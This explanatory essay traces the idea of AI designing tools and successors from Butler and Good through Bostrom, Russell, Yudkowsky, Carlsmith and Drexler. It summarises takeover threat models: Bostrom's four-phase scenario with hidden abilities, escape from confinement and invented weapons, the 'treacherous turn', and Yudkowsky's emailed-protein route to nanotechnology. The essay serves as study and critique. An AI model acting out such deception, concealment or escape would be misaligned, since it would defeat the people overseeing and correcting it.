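# AI systems that design tools, artefacts and their own successors: capability and risk

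## What does it mean for an AI system to create a tool, an artefact or a successor?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can make new things as well as use the things people give it. It can write a program to complete a task, design a protein or a computer chip, or help build the next AI system. Writers have speculated about machines that make machines since the mid-nineteenth century, and in the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. AI systems now do some of this work, so people can partly check the speculation against events.

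Many of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code. A language model on its own returns an answer and stops. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, and using the results to choose what to do next. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no widely accepted definition of the term. Even leading developers define it differently. OpenAI emphasizes independence from the user, while Anthropic describes models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

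### Tools, artefacts and successors

A tool is something a system uses to get a task done. For an AI agent it is usually software, and Lassiter and Bent describe tools as functions that an agent can call. An agent might send a request to a search engine or a calculator and get a result back. Developers supply many of these functions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the example of Toolformer, a 2023 method that trained a language model to decide when to call tools that people had already made, such as a calculator, a translation service or a calendar.

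Making a tool is different from using an existing one. Suppose an agent has to find every faulty entry in 10,000 files. It could open the files one at a time with the file reader it already has, or it could make a new tool by writing a short program that scans them all and keeping it for next time. A developer who gives an agent five functions can list the agent's tools, but an agent that writes and runs its own code can add to that list. New tools can change what a deployed system can do, so Sienicki and Sienicki want safety assessments to cover the model, tools, memory and permissions together.

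An artefact is anything, physical or digital, that exists by design. Examples include a chip, a machine, a program, and a protein that an AI system designs to stick to a particular virus.

A successor system is a later AI system that an earlier one helped to design, train or modify. For example, Anthropic claimed in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software (cited in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Insofar as Anthropic uses that code to train the next Claude, that model is a successor of the current one.

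These categories are based on what a thing is for, and they overlap. A successor system is also an artefact, and the file-scanning program is both a tool and an artefact.

### Designing a thing and building it

A design is a description, such as the sequence of amino acids in a protein, the layout of a circuit or the text of a program. Someone or something then has to build what it describes, test it and put it to use.

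With software, these stages almost merge, because the text of a program is very nearly the program itself. An agent with permission to run code can write, test and start using a program within minutes. A protein needs a laboratory to synthesise it and test whether it behaves as it did on a computer, and a chip needs a factory. A successor system falls somewhere in between, because its code is easy to copy but its training takes a great many processors, a lot of electricity and the consent of the processors' owners.

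An AI system may be very good at design and still build nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that any system needs some channel through which to affect the world, and that being able to describe an action does not mean it can carry it out. The channel can be a person, such as a chemist who does the physical work of following a model's recipe.

### How one product helps to make the next

Better tools can speed up research, and research can lead to better AI. For example, an agent might write a program that detects early which experiments will fail. A laboratory's researchers could use the computer time this saves to run more experiments, some of which might lead to a cheaper training method or to a chip that does the same calculations with less power. The laboratory's next AI system, trained with the new method on the new chips, would be more capable and would write better programs for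 the researchers.

Parts of this loop already exist. In AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind presented in 2025, a language model proposes changes to an algorithm, automated tests score them, and an evolutionary search builds on those that score well. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, AlphaEvolve improved computing infrastructure, including components of AI training.

Each link in this chain can fail, however. Someone has to establish that a proposed change is an improvement, the change has to work in practice, and it has to matter for later research. Speeding up one part of a project may also do little to speed up the whole. If coding takes 30 days of a 100-day project and experiments take the other 70, a tool that makes coding ten times faster shortens the project only to 73 days. The experiments, which have not sped up, are then the bottleneck that limits how fast the project can go.

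### Degrees of autonomy

Two AI systems may produce the same design with very different amounts of human involvement. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of methods for evaluating AI on data work, distinguishes assistance, where a person controls the process and hands over some well-defined parts of it, from autonomy, where the technology performs the task independently and has more freedom to choose how. Most real arrangements fall between the two.

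Feng and colleagues drew up a finer scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which names five levels after the role that remains for the user:

- As an operator, the user does the planning and the agent acts on request.
- As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any point.
- As a consultant, the user gives expertise and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them.
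- As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission.
- As an observer, the user can only watch.

In 2025 the scale's creators put Microsoft Copilot at the operator level and Devin, a software-writing agent, at the approver level. Such scales long predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort agents by risk, traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment.

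At the low end of AI involvement in creating a successor system, a researcher asks a model to fix one line of training code. At the high end, agents would choose the experiments, run them and start the next training run while people watched.

The scale measures how much freedom people have given a system, not how well the system uses it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomy as a property of how people engineer and deploy a system. An agent with broad permissions may still do long tasks badly, and a very capable one may work under close supervision. To interpret evidence that AI takes part in research, readers therefore also need to know what people still decided and how often the results were good.

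### What "self-improvement" usually means

Language models seldom rewrite their own code, although the phrase "self-improving AI" suggests that they do. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these can stay unchanged while people use it. A model that answers better after reading a new document has not modified itself, although the software around it may store notes for later.

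Recursive self-improvement is a broader process, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with little or no human work. Sienicki and Sienicki state that the improvement can run through a whole research operation made up of agents, people, automated tests and computers, and need not involve one AI rewriting itself. The process is recursive because gains from one round add to the capacity for further gains. A company could have the beginnings of such a process even if no model changed its own parameters.

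The same analysis separates three claims that people often conflate: that AI helps with AI research, that the resulting improvements make AI more helpful in the next round, and, much more strongly, that the research could continue with little human direction. AlphaEvolve is evidence for the first claim, as is The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that automated machine-learning studies from the idea to the written paper. Neither demonstrates a self-sustaining loop, because people supplied the goals, the computers and the means of checking results. Both systems are old by the field's standards, so their reliance on people is weaker evidence of what newer models can do.

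Salvaggio gives another reason to question the word "self". Automated improvement needs some signal that can replace a person's judgement. Tests provide one for code, since a program either passes or fails them. Salvaggio doubts that equally good signals exist for other parts of research, such as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again. If that is right, a loop could run fast in programming and still need people to decide what is worth trying.

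### Butler, von Neumann and Good

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". It was by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Machines already helped to make other machines, but he expected them to need people to reproduce until they had something like reproductive organs. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine, and it is hard to say how seriously to take it. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, reports that commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

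Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* counts any system that reliably reproduces machines as a reproductive system, so a machine need not copy itself unaided. It adds that other machines had produced nearly every machine then in existence. That was a fair description of a Victorian workshop, but the machines there only did the manufacturing, and people still drew the plans.

The mathematician John von Neumann developed a theory of the subject in the late 1940s. He argued that a machine above some minimum level of complexity can build others as complex as itself or more so. Below that level, he thought, machines follow the common-sense rule that a maker must be more complicated than its product, since it has to contain a full description of the product and the means of assembling it. If that rule held at every level, each generation of machines would be simpler than the last, yet living things have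 grown more complex over time.

*From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of the same history, explains the design. One unit builds whatever machine a tape describes, a second unit copies the tape, and a third coordinates them. If the tape describes the whole apparatus, the apparatus builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the tape. The apparatus uses the tape twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy, so the tape doesn't need to contain an endless series of descriptions of itself. Changes to the tape pass to the offspring, which can then perform harder tasks than the parent.

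Von Neumann worked out only one version of his self-reproducing machine in detail, on a grid of squares, before he died in 1957. His theory left out fuel and repair, but it showed that a machine could in principle make something more capable than itself. The improvement came from chance changes to the machine's instruction tape, not from a machine designing a better one.

Good, who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing, was interested in design. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. If the machine were selfish and unwilling to replace itself, Good suggested, people could let it improve itself instead, such as by growing. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

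The famous version of the argument came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, went so far as to make human survival depend on building such a machine early. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Premise: people will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Premise: designing machines is one of those activities.
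3. Therefore the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Premise: those machines could design better ones still, and the gains would keep coming.
5. Conclusion: there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good left the repetition in step 4 unstated. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers points out that if people designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than people, then it can design something better than itself. The same holds for the machine it designs, and so on. Chalmers also notes that the whole argument assumes intelligence is a single quantity on which different systems can be compared.

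Even so, a series of ever better machines need not be an explosion. If the first redesign gained 10 points on some scale and each later one gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach 20. A test of step 4 is therefore whether each generation of AI would arrive faster than the last. That depends on how much further progress each increase in research effort produces.

The premise about design can be tested more directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have both written about what an ability to invent would add to a machine's power. We can partly judge whether that ability is arriving by looking at whether agents make their own software tools, whether AI systems invent new physical things, and how much of the work of building the next AI system they can do. The last question also bears on the premise that people will build an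 ultraintelligent machine at all, since AI may do a good part of the building.

Good attached a condition to the argument, which Burden et al. (2023) quote in full in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Researchers now discuss this condition as alignment. Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It differs from misuse, in which a system may do exactly what a harmful person wants. Good's condition covers the question of whether a successor would keep the aims of the system that built it, and much of the question of how AI inventions could lead to catastrophe.

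Chalmers added that the intelligence explosion follows only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention. Laws and company rules for AI that builds AI are attempts to prevent the explosion, or at least delay it. Whether anyone writes them in time depends partly on how much attention the subject gets.

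## What role does invention play in Bostrom's account of superintelligence?

Good's argument ends with a machine that leaves human intelligence far behind. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks whether such a machine, which would begin only as software, could take control of the world. Bostrom defines "superintelligence" as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general fields. Invention would help such a system by making it more intelligent and by giving it power over physical things.

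Bostrom attributes humans' dominance over other animals to slightly better brains, which let them build up knowledge and technology over generations. A much more intelligent entity should therefore learn faster and invent things sooner.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted this in a review of the book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group. Davis noted that brains had grown far more before humans appeared, with no comparable gain in power. Bostrom likens the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse, but Davis asked whether an elephant and a mouse might be the better comparison. The guide adds that humans may owe their success to being good at storing and passing on information, not to general intelligence.

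Bostrom's book contains a partial answer to the guide's point, because software passes on information very well. A billion copies of one program could regularly pool their memories, so that each copy knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. Davis's doubt is harder to answer. More thinking produces more power only if a lack of thinking was the limit, and slow experiments may limit some inventions instead.

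### The six superpowers

To describe what a superintelligence could do, Bostrom lists six strategically important tasks and calls great skill at any of them a "superpower". He does not try to measure superintelligence on a scale such as IQ, because knowing that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455 would still give people no idea what it could do.

| Superpower | Skills involved | What it would let a system do |
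|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving minds | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals against intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Recruit helpers, talk its way out of confinement, sway governments |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Take over computers, money and infrastructure |
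| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies and planning their development | Create weapons, surveillance systems and spacecraft |
| Economic productivity | Skills for paid intellectual work | Earn money to buy hardware, services and influence |

A system has one of these superpowers only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one system can have a given superpower at a time. An AI that designed better chips than any engineer would not qualify, nor would one that earned its owners several billion dollars a year, which Bostrom points out is about a ten-thousandth of the world economy.

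This definition largely assumes the conclusion that a superintelligent system could overpower everyone else, since it describes a system able to out-invent them all combined. It is harder to establish whether any system could get that far ahead before others caught up.

### Technology research

This superpower combines the ability to design and model new technologies, such as a molecule or a weapon, with the ability to find a development path to them. A development path is the series of intermediate technologies that leads from what exists now to the desired technology.

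Bostrom imagines a specialised engineering AI. Its user describes in general terms what a new device should do, and the AI simulates molecules until it finds a suitable design. It then plans how to build the device, starting from existing biotechnology. Such a system might know nothing about politics or persuasion. Bostrom considers it conceivable but is not sure it would work, since real engineering also involves interpreting vague requests, foreseeing how a design will behave in use, fixing unexpected faults and obtaining materials. An AI that could do all of this would have fairly general abilities.

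In an endnote to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that where ingenuity and simulation cannot replace physical experiments, a superintelligence's advantage may depend on its access to laboratory equipment. Simulation might be enough to design an aircraft wing, because engineers understand the physics well, but finding out whether a drug slows ageing over ten years may require giving it to people and waiting. How much a superintelligence could invent quickly therefore depends on how many inventions can be developed without slow physical experiments, which Bostrom does not try to estimate.

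### Intelligence amplification

Two of Bostrom's six superpowers involve invention: technology research, which produces artefacts, and intelligence amplification, which produces better minds, including successor systems. Bostrom singles out intelligence amplification because a system that has it can develop the other five. An AI that excelled at AI research but had no social skills could build those skills into itself. Bostrom describes such skills as within the system's "indirect reach", meaning that it lacks them now but can create something that has them.

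For this reason Bostrom expects the crucial early system, a "seed AI" that starts the process of self-improvement, to be rather narrow. It needs to be good at mathematics, programming and computer science, but might be poor at nearly everything else.

Other superpowers could lead to the same result more slowly, though someone or something would still have to do the AI research. An AI that was brilliant at strategy might arrange for human researchers to concentrate on improving it. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that a highly persuasive AI could recruit AI researchers, and that a system could fund such work by earning or stealing money.

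### Which steps of the takeover need an invention?

Bostrom illustrates these abilities with a scenario in four phases.

1. **Pre-criticality.** Researchers build a seed AI. At first people do most of the work of improving it, and the AI gradually takes over more.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, and an intelligence explosion follows, at a speed that Bostrom models as the effort applied set against the difficulty of further progress. By the end the AI has all six superpowers.
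3. **Covert preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities. If it is confined to one computer, it persuades someone to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. It acquires money and gets things done in the physical world through hired or deceived people, or through automated laboratories.
4. **Overt implementation.** The AI no longer needs secrecy. It might kill everyone with a weapon that it invented and spread during the third phase. If it was sure that nobody could stop it, it might simply cover the Earth with power plants and computing centres, and people would die as their habitat disappeared.

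Only the second phase strictly requires the AI to invent anything. Hiding, persuading, hacking and earning money all work with existing technology. Even in the last phase, Bostrom allows that an AI could gain power by manipulating politics or financial markets, or by taking over existing weapons. He thinks these routes might be needlessly slow for a system that could build its own machines.

One version of the third phase, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, relies much more on invention. An AI works out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, orders the matching DNA from laboratories by email, and tricks or pays someone to mix the contents of the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines, eventually leading to advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom notes that only the first and last steps need the technology research superpower.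 The other steps take no more than human intelligence, and one helper could do all the physical work.

AI programs such as AlphaFold have since learned to predict how proteins fold, without having any of the six superpowers. Designing proteins that work together as a tiny factory is much harder.

Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on such details, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. On this view, a concrete story sets a lower bound on what the system could achieve. But it does so only if the story would work. If getting from a crude protein machine to a useful factory took decades of failed experiments, Yudkowsky's version would set no such bound.

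### Why nanotechnology appears, and what remains without it

Molecular nanotechnology, as Bostrom uses the term, means building things with atomic precision, perhaps with tiny machines that can also copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. In his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom had already warned that it might enable weapons far more destructive than nuclear bombs.

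In Bostrom's takeover scenario, nanotechnology could let the AI prepare unnoticed, because a weapon that copies itself can start from a microscopic supply. Molecular machines also work much faster than human hands, and an AI that had them could build its own infrastructure without human workers.

If such machines turn out to be impossible, the AI would need mines, factories and people for much longer, and people would have more time to notice what was happening and refuse to help. The AI could still use politics and hacking. Bostrom's general conclusion is that a superintelligence with no rivals and no effective safeguards would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals, and this does not depend on any particular technology.

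Bostrom even argues that a patient, united agent could eventually spread through much of the universe starting with today's technology, or perhaps with stone axes and fire. But this assumes that nobody opposes it. In the takeover scenario, people would presumably resist, and nanotechnology would help the AI most in overcoming that resistance. Without nanotechnology, an AI takeover would be slower and less certain, but still possible.

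People might also invent nanotechnology before superintelligence. Bostrom thinks this order would be worse, because a well-designed superintelligence could reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. His argument relies on what he calls the technological completion conjecture: if research continues, people or machines will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom later considered whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation.

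### Technological perfection

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis offers a reason why a superintelligence would invent things. It holds that some intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. These goals include survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, more resources and better technology, which Bostrom calls "technological perfection".

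Better technology can give an agent more of what it values from the same inputs. Take an AI whose only final goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. A faster algorithm would give it more digits from the same computer, a better chip would give it more digits from the same electricity, and a cheaper power station would let it run more chips. The AI would have a reason to invent all three, even though none of them is part of its final goal.

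Bostrom notes that an agent must still weigh the benefits of a technology against the resources needed to develop it, learn to use it and integrate it with existing technology. He adds that whether a technology is better depends on the agent's goals. Mechanical looms made cloth more efficiently, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods had good reason to oppose them.

The case is strongest for what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rivals. Even a singleton might leave some things uninvented:

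- It may foresee no use for the technology.
- Development may cost more than the technology is worth to it.
- Its final goals may rule out certain kinds of research.
- The technology may threaten its own stability, for example by making rebellion easier.
- It may have made a binding commitment not to develop the technology.

A singleton would also lack one of the main reasons governments develop weapons, which is that their rivals might do so first.

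The thesis is about what an agent would have reason to do, and some goals provide much stronger reasons than others. An AI that calculates digits of pi would always have more to calculate and could keep benefiting from faster chips, while an AI whose only goal is to translate one letter by noon would gain almost nothing from designing one. The argument therefore applies best to systems that have open-ended goals and plan far ahead, and it does not show that developers will build such systems.

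### Agar's objection

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) disputes a different part of the account. Agar grants that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of wiping out humanity, but denies that AI research is likely to produce such a superintelligence.

Agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out in the world, comes in degrees. IBM's Watson, which beat champion players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. Agar expects the first AI systems that act in the world to be clumsy, so people would notice any harmful goals early. An AI for studying cancer that decided to cause cancer instead might start advising people to smoke and use sunbeds, and someone would surely ask why. Programmers could then correct it and try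 again. Agar expects that later, when AI systems were more capable, there would be many of them, and they would keep any dangerous one in check.

Agar therefore compares controlling AI to making longer-lasting batteries for electric cars. Nobody has the solution yet, but people know roughly where it will come from.

Bostrom's book, published two years earlier, contains the nearest thing to a reply. An AI with harmful goals might behave well while it was weak, so that people would trust and release it, and show its real goals only when they could no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". If this is possible, a long record of safe behaviour is weak evidence of what a more capable system will do.

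Agar could respond that AI systems will be bad at deception before they are good at it, so people will catch the early attempts. The strength of this response depends largely on whether correcting a system removes the harmful goal or only teaches the system to hide it better. Agar imagined programmers rewriting the offending lines of code, but a large language model's parameters contain no such lines, and it is hard to tell whether retraining has removed the goal or hidden it.

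Clumsiness also offers less protection against dangerous inventions than against a takeover. An AI that can't carry out a plan may still design a weapon for someone else to use. Agar worries about malevolent people controlling AI systems that know a great deal but act clumsily, and proposes giving AI systems a moral education, as parents do with children, so that the systems refuse to help.

Whether many AI systems would restrain one another depends partly on how quickly they improve. Bostrom thinks one project would probably gain a decisive lead if the move from human-level AI to superintelligence took months or less, or perhaps even a few years. A transition lasting decades would fit Agar's picture better. But dangerous inventions could appear before any one system dominates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century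 of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons of mass destruction.

### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

Bostrom's later work pays more attention to what could go right. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes that superintelligence arrives and things go well, and asks how people would find purpose when machines could do all their work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers when to launch such a system, given that people will die in the meantime.

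The inventions that matter most in the 2026 paper are medical. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to speed up biology enormously, cure diseases and reverse ageing. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, whereas the average person alive now has about 40 years left. Suppose that launching a superintelligence at once carried a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. Launching would still raise average life expectancy, compared with never launching, as long as

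(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

That figure depends on what the superintelligence invents. Bostrom also considers a case in which ageing remains unsolved and people gain only 20 years of life. The same calculation then gives (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the acceptable risk falls to about 33%. Davis's question about how much power intelligence brings therefore matters for the benefits of superintelligence as well as its dangers.

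Bostrom's reasoning has moved closer to Agar's in some respects. Agar compared AI research to a morning jog, which slightly raises the immediate risk of a heart attack but is worth it for the benefits. Bostrom now compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In the 2026 paper, he also accepts that superintelligence may arrive through a series of gradual advances rather than a single launch. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. For many of the cases he models, he recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing before full use.

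Agar and Bostrom still disagree about the danger. Agar thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, while Bostrom's calculations include cases where it is almost certain. Bostrom also expects harmful inventions to arrive before helpful ones. AI systems just short of human-level generality could help people make new biological weapons or swarms of autonomous drones, but new medicines would need long clinical trials before they saved many lives.

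*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who are alive now, whereas *Superintelligence* (2014) was largely concerned with the whole future of humanity. Because the paper answers a narrower question, it does not withdraw the book's warnings. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom explains that the original plan was to analyse the wider question too, but that this would have made the paper too long.

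## How do Russell and other writers treat machines that invent and build machines?

Bostrom asks what a superintelligence could invent and how its inventions might help it take control. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) largely assumes the ability to invent and asks what a machine would use it for.

A general-purpose AI could by definition do whatever people can do, so its owner could get an invention by asking for it. Russell's example is the search engine, which took people decades of mathematics, programming and experiment. In one survey the median American adult wanted at least $17,500 to give up search engines for a year, which Russell scales up to tens of trillions of dollars worldwide. If search engines did not yet exist, the owner of a superintelligent AI could get the technology just by asking. If a task needed a thousand people, a thousand connected copies of the AI could do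 it better.

### The objective comes first

Russell argues that the danger comes from what people ask such a machine to do. Suppose they ask it to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It invents a catalyst that speeds up a chemical reaction between the sea and the air, and the oceans recover. But the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone slowly suffocates. The catalyst does what people asked for, but they forgot to specify that the air must stay breathable.

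A machine can do exactly what it was asked and still cause harm, because the request was incomplete. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable, because a machine that is better at inventing finds more extreme ways to satisfy an incomplete request.

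Like Bostrom, Russell argues that a machine would not need a special urge to invent, because more computing power and knowledge would serve almost any objective. He uses this to strengthen Good's argument, reasoning that an ultraintelligent machine could improve its own design and probably would, since it would expect to benefit. Russell grants that the gains might shrink and an intelligence explosion might never happen, but if it did, people would have no time to correct a bad objective.

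In a short passage on recursive self-improvement, Russell considers whether a machine's aims would survive the process. He imagines a robot, Robbie Mark I, that knows exactly what its owner, Harriet, wants but isn't clever enough to satisfy her fully, so it builds a better robot, Robbie Mark II. Mark I has good reason to give Mark II everything it knows about Harriet's preferences, because that will make Harriet better off, which is Mark I's whole purpose. If Mark I is unsure about some of her preferences, it has the same reason to pass on its uncertainty. Russell suggests that an intelligence explosion might therefore be safe.

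Russell then gives two reasons for doubt. Mark II is more advanced than Mark I, so Mark I cannot work out everything that Mark II will do. Nor does anyone have a precise mathematical definition of what it means for a machine to have a purpose. For example, AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, seems to want to win, but when it calculates that a perfect opponent would beat it, it plays more or less at random and sets no traps. If researchers cannot state exactly what AlphaGo is trying to do, they cannot prove that a robot's successor has the same purpose as the robot.

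Russell admits that researchers can barely analyse simple decision-making systems, let alone "machines intelligent enough to design their own successors", and concludes, "We have work to do."

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, quotes these lines and remarks on how quickly the prospect has become real, with AI companies starting to pursue what had been an abstract idea for half a century. Conitzer, a computer scientist, is not sure that anyone understands the simpler systems much better now than in 2019.

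Russell proposes building machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences and that remain uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to check with people before releasing the catalyst. This design does not limit what the machine can invent, and it protects people only if developers adopt it.

### From thought to physical power

Yudkowsky is more concerned with how a program could come to control anything physical, and answers that it would do so mainly by inventing the means. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) estimated that a scenario in which an AI orders proteins by email might take about a week from when a fast AI first became able to solve the protein folding problem. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that week as roughly 19,500 years, so it would have plenty of time to think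 of a better plan than Yudkowsky's. The AI would use each ability it gained to acquire the next.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a fuller case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its accompanying online essays. One of these essays, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, starts from nearly the same comparison with other species as Bostrom does, and concludes that much of a smarter AI's power should come from its ability to invent.

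The essay then argues that much remains to be invented. Algae are already microscopic factories that run on sunlight and copy themselves, fantastical as that may sound, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Like all living cells, they contain ribosomes, molecular machines that can assemble almost any protein from coded instructions. Proteins can in turn organise harder materials, such as bone.

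Yudkowsky and Soares regard biology as a lower bound on what is possible, because a designer that could plan ahead and choose its materials should be able to do better than evolution. Evolution keeps accidental changes that help and cannot plan several changes at once. Even a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3% takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. One nerve in the giraffe runs from the brain down the whole neck and back up to the throat, a detour of several metres that any engineer would remove. Proteins mostly hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond.

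The essay also cites a successful prediction of this kind. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated, partly from how compactly DNA stores information, that all the books in the world would fit into a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. A modern two-terabyte memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much and takes up more space. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this impressively close for a forecast made when computers ran on vacuum tubes.

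The argument is strong on whether such machines are possible and weaker on whether an AI could build them soon. An alga shows that a tiny machine can copy itself, but not how long it would take to design a different one. Feynman's example supports the possibility of miniaturisation but also suggests that progress can be slow, since a vast industry has worked on it for more than sixty years and still has not reached his figure. Yudkowsky and Soares accept some of this uncertainty. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they call the specific technologies in their book speculative, but think it easier to predict that a superintelligence would get close to the limits of physics.

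Drexler has become more optimistic about how soon nanotechnology might arrive. His essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* argues that AI's success at protein engineering has opened a path to molecular machinery. But he also says readers can largely set this prospect aside, because other things AI makes physically possible would be transformative enough.

### New technology as one source of power among several

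*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives invention a smaller role. It sets out a six-step argument that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power. Carlsmith lists scientific research and engineering among these tasks, but also strategy and persuasion, so a system that excelled only at politics could qualify.

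In a footnote, Carlsmith writes that the ability to create and use technology better than humans is one of the key things that make advanced AI "formidable". The most powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, and AI systems could also form groups and develop technology. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement or a sudden leap in ability, and the argument would still work if AI improved gradually and never designed its own successor.

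Carlsmith is most concerned with whether a system seeks power against people's wishes. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but passive, an AI with reasons to keep its power would try to evade efforts to contain it, and any technology it invented would make it harder to stop. Carlsmith first put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

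### Research without a single researcher

The accounts so far mostly imagine an AI that pursues goals of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that this picture began as an idealised model of human decision-making, and that real AI systems are often quite unlike minds. He starts instead from how people produce AI and what they use it for.

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of slides that Drexler presented at a workshop in January 2019, reduces the argument to a few steps:

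1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. Research and development is a collection of tasks.
3. AI systems perform tasks, and will be able to perform more of them.
4. So AI systems can increasingly do the research that produces AI systems, and the technology improves recursively.
5. The eventual result is a comprehensive range of AI services, including services that develop new services.

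Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes a service, in Drexler's sense, as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might suggest changes to a training method, another might test them, and a third might look for security flaws in the code. Each could be superhuman at its own job. Together they would keep improving AI, though none of them would redesign itself or have plans for the future.

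Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents, but he describes them as one kind of product that AI services can supply, not as "a natural or necessary engine of progress" (quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*). Good's argument ties an explosion in AI capability to an ultraintelligent machine, whereas on Drexler's account the explosion could happen without such a machine at its centre.

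AlphaEvolve fits this description well, since it does a bounded job that people set for it. Agents that work for hours towards a broad goal fit it less well, and a set of bounded services can't easily replace everything they do. For example, someone who wants an AI to make as much money as possible with hardly any supervision is asking for an agent. Drexler calls the framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", and its accuracy as a description depends partly on which kind of system people will pay for.

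### Would a planner recommend becoming an agent?

It may also be hard to keep a system that plans from becoming one that acts. In this debate, a "tool AI" is not a tool that an agent uses. It is an AI that only answers questions or recommends plans, and leaves people to carry them out. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that such an AI might advise people to abandon the arrangement:

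1. Someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have.
2. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else they own.
3. The best plans make full use of the most effective resources.
4. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it.

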